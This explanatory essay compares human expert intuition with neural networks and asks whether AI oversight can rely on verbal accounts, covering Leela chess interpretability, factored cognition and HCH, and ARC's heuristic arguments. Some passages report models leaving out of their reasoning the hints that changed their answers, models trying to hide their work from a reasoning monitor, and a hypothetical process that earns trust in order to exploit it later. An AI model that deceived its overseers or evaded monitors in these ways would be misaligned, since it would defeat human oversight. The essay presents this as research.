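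The strangest test was Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network came last in its tournament, behind five weakened versions of another program. It won only 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black, whose goal it had never trained for. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess and also serves Black's aim in Horde, so a simple rule of thumb can be of some use in a new game, though the network still played poorly. But this network learned by copying Stockfish, and Leela's, which learned from self-play, might behave differently.

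### Rules inside, but no readable list

The two accounts of expert intuition are compatible, at least for a network. Leela's evaluator consists of weights learned in training, with no written rules of chess strategy. Yet training produced parts that detect knights, track which squares a rook protects and carry information back from a future move to the present one. Sandmann and colleagues contrast this with language models that do arithmetic through a collection of heuristics without any general method.

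Finding rules in the network does not mean that someone could explain it by writing them all down. At 50 entries per page, a master's supposed 50,000 chunks would fill a thousand pages, and the features that Lin and colleagues extracted would fill nearly 10,000. The list would still be incomplete, because the substitute layers only approximate the original ones. They account for more than 60 per cent of the variation in every layer's output, but in some layers they miss a good deal of it.

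Even a reader with unlimited patience could not tell what a feature contributes from its rule alone. The rule "one of the player's own pawns stands here" is clear, but nobody could guess from it that switching the feature off on g2 would reveal a checkmate on h7. As in a hand-written evaluation, a feature's contribution depends on the other features, and here the important features also change from move to move. When Lin and colleagues compared the hundred most influential features for each of the network's top two moves, the overlap was only about 7 per cent of the combined set, so an explanation of one choice would cover little of the next.

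Smolensky expected something like this when he argued that descriptions in ordinary concepts can be only approximately true of an intuitive processor. The rule about skewers, for example, describes the right kind of position but doesn't accurately predict when the feature will respond. Short rules can still be useful if people treat them as approximations. Acting on the rule that the last layers favor safe moves too much recovered most of the forgotten puzzles. But it also lost 129 puzzles that the network had been getting right, and the rule doesn't let us identify those puzzles in advance.

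## Ramanujan and language models: can a verbal account stand in for the process?

Researchers can read parts of Leela's network but can't yet write down everything it does. Some proposals for supervising AI systems make the more ambitious assumption that people could do any hard thinking in small steps stated in words. If so, enough people working together could reach a powerful system's conclusions for themselves and catch its mistakes. The usual counterexample is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for giving answers without being able to say where they came from.

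### Splitting a problem among copies

AI safety researchers call this assumption the *factored cognition hypothesis*. Its best-known version is a thought experiment by Paul Christiano called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person has a short time, say fifteen minutes, to answer a question. He may write down smaller questions and pass each one to an exact copy of himself, who knows nothing about the problem except what is written in the question. Each copy can consult further copies in the same way, which is why the name contains itself. Each copy then returns its answer to whoever asked the question.

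If everyone asks five questions and the tree has ten levels below the first person, about 12 million copies take part. Together they put in about 350 years of thinking, although none of them works for more than fifteen minutes.

Nobody can assemble such a tree, so researchers hope to train a model to approximate it. In *iterated amplification*, a person answers questions with help from copies of the current model. Training then teaches the model to give those answers directly, and the person uses the improved model in the next round. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, and each tries to expose flaws in the other's case. Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* explains that both methods aim at the answer a huge tree of people would give. The hypothesis is that such a tree can do any task we care about. Shah calls this controversial because many people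 think some tasks need a large context or a flash of intuition.

Mammograms illustrate the worry about context. Radiologists get some information from a glimpse of a whole breast, even where no tumour is visible. If each copy saw only one small square of the image, no copy would get that information, and nobody knows which question about the squares would recover it.

Christiano also wanted the tree to have all the information that the system it supervises has. For example, if a loan-assessment system has detected that an applicant is lying, the tree should be able to detect it too. In his terms, the tree would then *epistemically dominate* the system.

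### The continued fraction

In a short 2019 post called *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu asked whether this was possible for a system that thought like Ramanujan. He retold a story about a puzzle that the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis put to Ramanujan. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, and the numbers below house x add up to the same total as the numbers above it. The task is to find n and x, given that n is between 50 and 500.

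Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the problem for streets of every length. When Mahalanobis asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he had seen immediately that the problem called for a continued fraction. He said he then asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

The steps that Ramanujan left out are not long. The two totals are equal when

x(x − 1)/2 = n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2

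which simplifies to 2x² = n(n + 1). Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 gives 8x² + 1 = (2n + 1)². If p stands for 2n + 1 and q for 2x, this becomes

p² − 2q² = 1

Mathematicians call this a Pell equation, and its solutions come from the continued fraction for the square root of 2:

√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

Cutting the fraction off at successive points gives 1/1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, gives a p and q that solve the equation. From 577/408 we get n = 288 and x = 204, the only answer in the range.

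Zhu accepted that reasoning in explicit steps is good enough to check Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have proved most of them, but he doubted that it could produce them. He knew of no mathematician since who had worked in Ramanujan's style, and saw no reason to think that a tree of people exchanging short messages would do better. Shah used the same example on a podcast to illustrate a common intuition against factored cognition, and said that people like Ramanujan would be the hard cases.

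The puzzle is a weaker example than it first appears. One reader of Zhu's post replied that an experienced mathematician could spot the Pell equation within a minute, and that its link to continued fractions is standard. Continued fractions were also one of Ramanujan's main subjects. His answer therefore looks like recognition in Simon's sense, where a familiar pattern brings a method to mind.

Another famous story has a similar explanation. Ramanujan's colleague G. H. Hardy remarked that his taxi had a dull number, 1729, and Ramanujan answered that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, says that Ramanujan had written this down before he came to England. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked out his results and that nothing simply "came to" him.

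That is an informed opinion, but a proof found later doesn't show how Ramanujan found the theorem. Zhu's objection also doesn't depend on Ramanujan. For thirty years, nearly all experts had reasoned their way to the same opening. TD-Gammon rated a different one higher, and the experts could confirm that it was better by trying it.

### Studying the system instead of copying it

Wei Dai suggested that the tree could examine the theorem-proving system, figure out how and why it worked, and then reason in the same way, instead of rediscovering Ramanujan's theorems unaided. This seemed possible to him, but he questioned Christiano's assumption that the tree would need only a fixed multiple of the supervised system's resources. Dai thought the resources required could grow much faster, because the tree might have to make sense of a confusing algorithm and develop new theory to explain it.

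The difference matters for a system with many interacting parts. Going from twenty parts to forty would double the tree's work if it only had to examine each part alone, but would multiply the work by about a million if it had to examine every combination.

The chess research supports Dai's concern but doesn't show how fast the required effort grows. Lin and colleagues published rules for 21 of the 491,520 features they extracted from Leela's network, and some of those rules missed most cases in which the feature was active. But a few researchers did this work with ordinary tools, and a tree of millions could do far more.

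Another reader proposed that the tree could reject any computation it failed to understand within its budget. This would be safer, but if the tree rejected the best theorem prover, it would avoid Zhu's problem by giving up the theorems that system could prove.

Dai also argued that if people understood everything a network does while they trained it, they would in effect be writing the program by hand, through many small changes to the weights. He doubted that this method could compete with ordinary training, whose great advantage is that nobody needs to understand the result.

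Christiano answered that the overseer, the person or system supervising the model, only needs to understand what facts the model "knows". His example was linear regression, the method behind the formulas that copied clinicians. A computer finds the weights far more easily than a person could choose them, but the finished formula probably contains no facts that its user doesn't know.

This answer works well for a formula with eleven weights, because anyone can read from it which test scores count and whether each one raises or lowers the result. It is less reassuring for a network with 270 million weights. Christiano's distinction reduces what people have to find out, but they still need a way to find it out. He also accepted that his definition of what a model knows was fuzzy.

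### Trust earned on cases we can check

People could also trust an intuition because it has worked. Christiano thought this was legitimate even for his ideal overseer. If a process keeps proposing theorems, and every one that mathematicians can test turns out to be true, mathematicians have good reason to believe the next one.

Two explanations fit such a record equally well. The process may always be right, or it may be right only in cases that someone can check. Suppose we start with the beliefs in the first column of the table, then check some of the process's claims and find them all correct.

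| Possible explanation | Before checking | After 10 correct claims | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 9% | 89% | 90% |
| Right only where we can check | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Right half the time | 90% | 1% | Almost 0% |

Ten successes nearly eliminate the third explanation. But the first remains nine times as probable as the second, however many claims we check, because both predict every success. So our confidence that the process is always right cannot exceed 90 per cent, and this limit depends entirely on what we believed at the start.

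Dai worried that the second explanation might end up with a probability of almost a half, which would be dangerous in a scheme that relied on such judgements repeatedly. Christiano asked where the half came from. He also thought that a process of this kind would usually be harmless when wrong. He was more concerned about a process that gave true answers to win trust and exploited that trust later. Its answers would look no different until then, so the overseer would have to know what was going on inside it.

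Number theory has a natural example of the harmless kind. A standard formula called the logarithmic integral estimates the number of primes below x, and its estimate is slightly too high for every x that anyone has checked by counting. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the estimate switches between too high and too low infinitely often. A mathematician who trusted the pattern because it had never failed would have been wrong, and no practical amount of counting would have revealed the mistake.

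The second explanation deserves a higher starting probability for a trained system than for a human mathematician, because training corrects a network only on cases where error can be measured. This can lead to mistakes without any intention to deceive. In Leela's network, a preference for safe moves worked well in the positions used in training, but in rarer positions it overrode winning moves the network had already found. Researchers could discover this only because the puzzles had known solutions.

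### Does all thinking have hidden steps?

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, rejected the idea that intuition is a special way of thinking. When someone asks for 5 × 8, most adults just think "40". They can't see how their brain produced the answer, just as Ramanujan couldn't see how his brain produced his results. But they wouldn't call it intuition, because they could easily justify the answer by adding five eights. Similarly, a mathematician may feel that a conjecture is true and find a short proof two minutes later. The proof can't have caused the feeling, but the mathematician will now cite it and stop mentioning intuition. Harth concluded that people use the word "intuition" for results they can't explain afterwards.

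He described each person as having a library of *primitives*, computations the brain carries out without the person being aware of the steps. A programmer may know immediately that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while someone else has to double 2 nine times. Ramanujan's primitives went much further. A chess master has primitives for judging who is winning from the arrangement of the pieces.

This removes the mystery from Ramanujan but does not rescue factored cognition, as Harth himself pointed out. The copies in HCH can divide a question, but each still answers with primitives that nobody can divide. They must either manage with the primitives they start with or help each other learn new ones, and most primitives take years of practice to learn, while a copy has only fifteen minutes. Starting with an expert helps, but the expert can't learn many new primitives during the task.

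The chick-sexing results suggest that Harth was partly too pessimistic. Once two researchers had found the right words for a useful new primitive, beginners learned it from a one-page sheet in about a minute. A tree could pass such a sheet to every copy. But the sheet left out the rare types that professionals spend years learning. So a tree could acquire the part of a skill that somebody has described, though the original difficulty concerned the rest.

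Harth's definition also does not require an explanation to describe the process accurately. A fluent but false account of a judgement would still count as an explanation, and people would stop calling the judgement intuition. Most of the catchers Reed and colleagues questioned gave a wrong account of where they had just been looking. Researchers can rarely compare a person's account with the process itself, but they sometimes can with a language model, because they can record and change its activations.

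### How a language model adds

A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues investigated how several such models answer short arithmetic questions without writing out any steps. They found that a fairly small number of units accounted for most of the models' performance. Many of these units responded to one simple pattern in the numbers, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder, and each unit raised the scores of the answers that fitted its pattern. They found neither a general procedure for adding nor a simple memory of past sums.

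An invented example shows how such rules can give an exact answer together. Suppose the question is 36 + 59 and four rules apply.

| Rule | Points | 85 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 90 and 99 | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The answer ends in 5 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| The answer is between 85 and 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| The answer is odd | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **4** | **6** | **3** |

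None of the rules performs addition, but together they give 95 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues called this kind of mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They tested it by switching off units, and the model got worse mainly on questions where those units' rules applied. So the rules are at least part of what causes the model's answers, and each can be stated in a sentence.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) reports a similar finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. The part that handled the last digits was also active in texts with no explicit sum, such as when the model had to predict the year of a journal issue from its volume number.

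The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15 and carrying the 1. Nothing they had found in the network matched this description. They suggested that the model had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately because that helped it predict text. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made the same kind of mistake when they explained a choice with a plausible reason instead of the real one.

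The schoolbook method is an excellent fitted rule here. It gives the right answer to every sum, so this verbal account can safely stand in for the process when a supervisor only wants to check the model's answer. But it would not help the supervisor predict the model's mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, whereas a model whose estimate of the answer's size is slightly off might get something quite different.

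### When the words are part of the work

A model that writes out its working before it answers, by contrast, can use that text in the calculation, as a person uses notes on paper. If it writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", it can read those words while it calculates the next digit. Many newer models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and in that respect they resemble the people in Christiano's tree.

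Even so, such passages can leave out what determined the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint evidently changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

The models could take the answers to these questions directly from the hint, without writing anything about it. In the same year, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied harder tasks that a model could complete only by working through the steps in writing. On these tasks, the models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning, and usually needed substantial help to do so. So a written account is most trustworthy when the model cannot do the task without it.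 This is encouraging for factored cognition, but Ramanujan could reach the answer without the steps. As models improve, they may also be able to do more without writing anything.

### Models that can report their weights

Language models sometimes give accurate accounts of judgements they make without written working. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays. For each kind of choice, the researchers gave each property a random weight, so natural light might count twice as much as a quiet street, for example. The models saw examples of choices that followed these weights but never saw the weights themselves.

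The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each property. The answers matched fairly well the weights they had learned from the choices. Since those weights were random, the models couldn't have got them right by repeating common opinions about what people want in a flat. Hoffman's judges had faced much the same task when they divided 100 points among their cues. But Hoffman had to infer the actual weights from the judges' verdicts, whereas Plunkett and colleagues had set them.

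Training the models to report some of their weights also made them better at reporting others, including those behind choices that this experiment had not taught them. The ability to describe a judgement can therefore improve separately from the judgement itself. In human studies, by contrast, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that a more ordinary kind of feedback, showing people their own fitted weights, helped them learn better.

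Plunkett and colleagues taught the models a weighted sum of a few named properties, which is about the easiest kind of judgement to put into words, so the models' success is little evidence that anyone could describe the thousands of features behind a chess move. A correct report also doesn't prove that the model examined its own workings. Training on the choices may have changed both the model's choices and its statements about flats, without either affecting the other.

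Felix Binder and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model predicted it, even when the second was generally more capable. This suggests the first model had some information about itself that was not in the record of its behaviour. The advantage appeared on simple tasks and disappeared on more complex ones.

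In October 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran a more direct test. He found the pattern of activations that represented a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activations while asking whether the model noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the most successful of the models he tested, named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting, and almost never reported an unusual thought when he had added nothing. When it named the concept, the inserted activity had caused the report, so the report was not just a plausible guess. But the model missed most of the concepts, even though each had a simple name. It might be unable to report a pattern that has no name, such as those found in AlphaZero.

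### Arguments that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, has tried to develop explanations that do not depend on words. A computer could use these explanations, called *heuristic arguments*, to predict a network's behaviour even if no person could understand them. A heuristic argument could be as long and complicated as the network it describes, so the name has little to do with rules of thumb. Unlike a mathematical proof, it supports an estimate without making it certain.

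The argument goes to a program called a *heuristic estimator*, written G(Y | π), where Y is the quantity to estimate and π is the argument. In the Center's simple example, Y is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before any roots are calculated, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If an argument shows that the digit for 101 is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. If another shows that the digit for 102 is 4, the estimate returns to 90. With all twenty calculations, the estimate would be exact.

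For a network, Y might be its average error on the training examples, and π would contain facts about its weights that explain why that error is low. This could help with processes that are right only where people can check. Suppose the network answers a new question well, and the estimator uses the same argument to predict its error there. If the predicted error is also low, the reasons for the network's earlier success apply to the new case. If it is high, the network must have succeeded for some other reason, and an overseer should investigate before relying on it. The Center calls this a *mechanistic anomaly*.

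The method could also estimate the chance of a rare disaster. If a network does something catastrophic once in a billion cases, a million random tests will find nothing about 99.9 per cent of the time. An argument about how the network works might still show that such a disaster is possible and roughly how likely it is.

The Center's researchers see heuristic arguments as a middle course between proof and interpretability research. A proof that a large network will behave well is probably out of reach, and interpretability research mostly works only where people can understand the concepts inside the network. A heuristic argument wouldn't have to be certain or understandable to people. If it were applied to a system like Ramanujan, it wouldn't have to contain anything that he could have said or that another mathematician could follow.

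But nobody has yet found a general estimator of this kind. In 2024 the Center's researchers proposed that a good one should be unable to predict its own errors. If it could predict that an estimate was too low, it should already have raised it. They tried two ways of making this principle precise. The first required the estimator to make estimates about its own estimates, but a program could meet that requirement by handling such questions as a special case, without making its other estimates any better. The second required the estimator's errors to average zero over a chosen set of problems. The researchers ran into obstacles on two mathematical test problems, even with a small set of simple arguments. They rejected this version and left the right formulation open.

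Even with a good estimator, a person or a computer would still have to find the arguments. If the number of steps needed to explain a network's behaviour rose steeply with the network's size, Dai's objection to the tree of people would apply here too. A computer could search for arguments much faster than people can, and it would not have to translate every feature into a familiar concept. But people would have to trust the estimator's output without understanding the reasons for it, much as a hatchery trusts a chick sexer whose mistakes it has counted.
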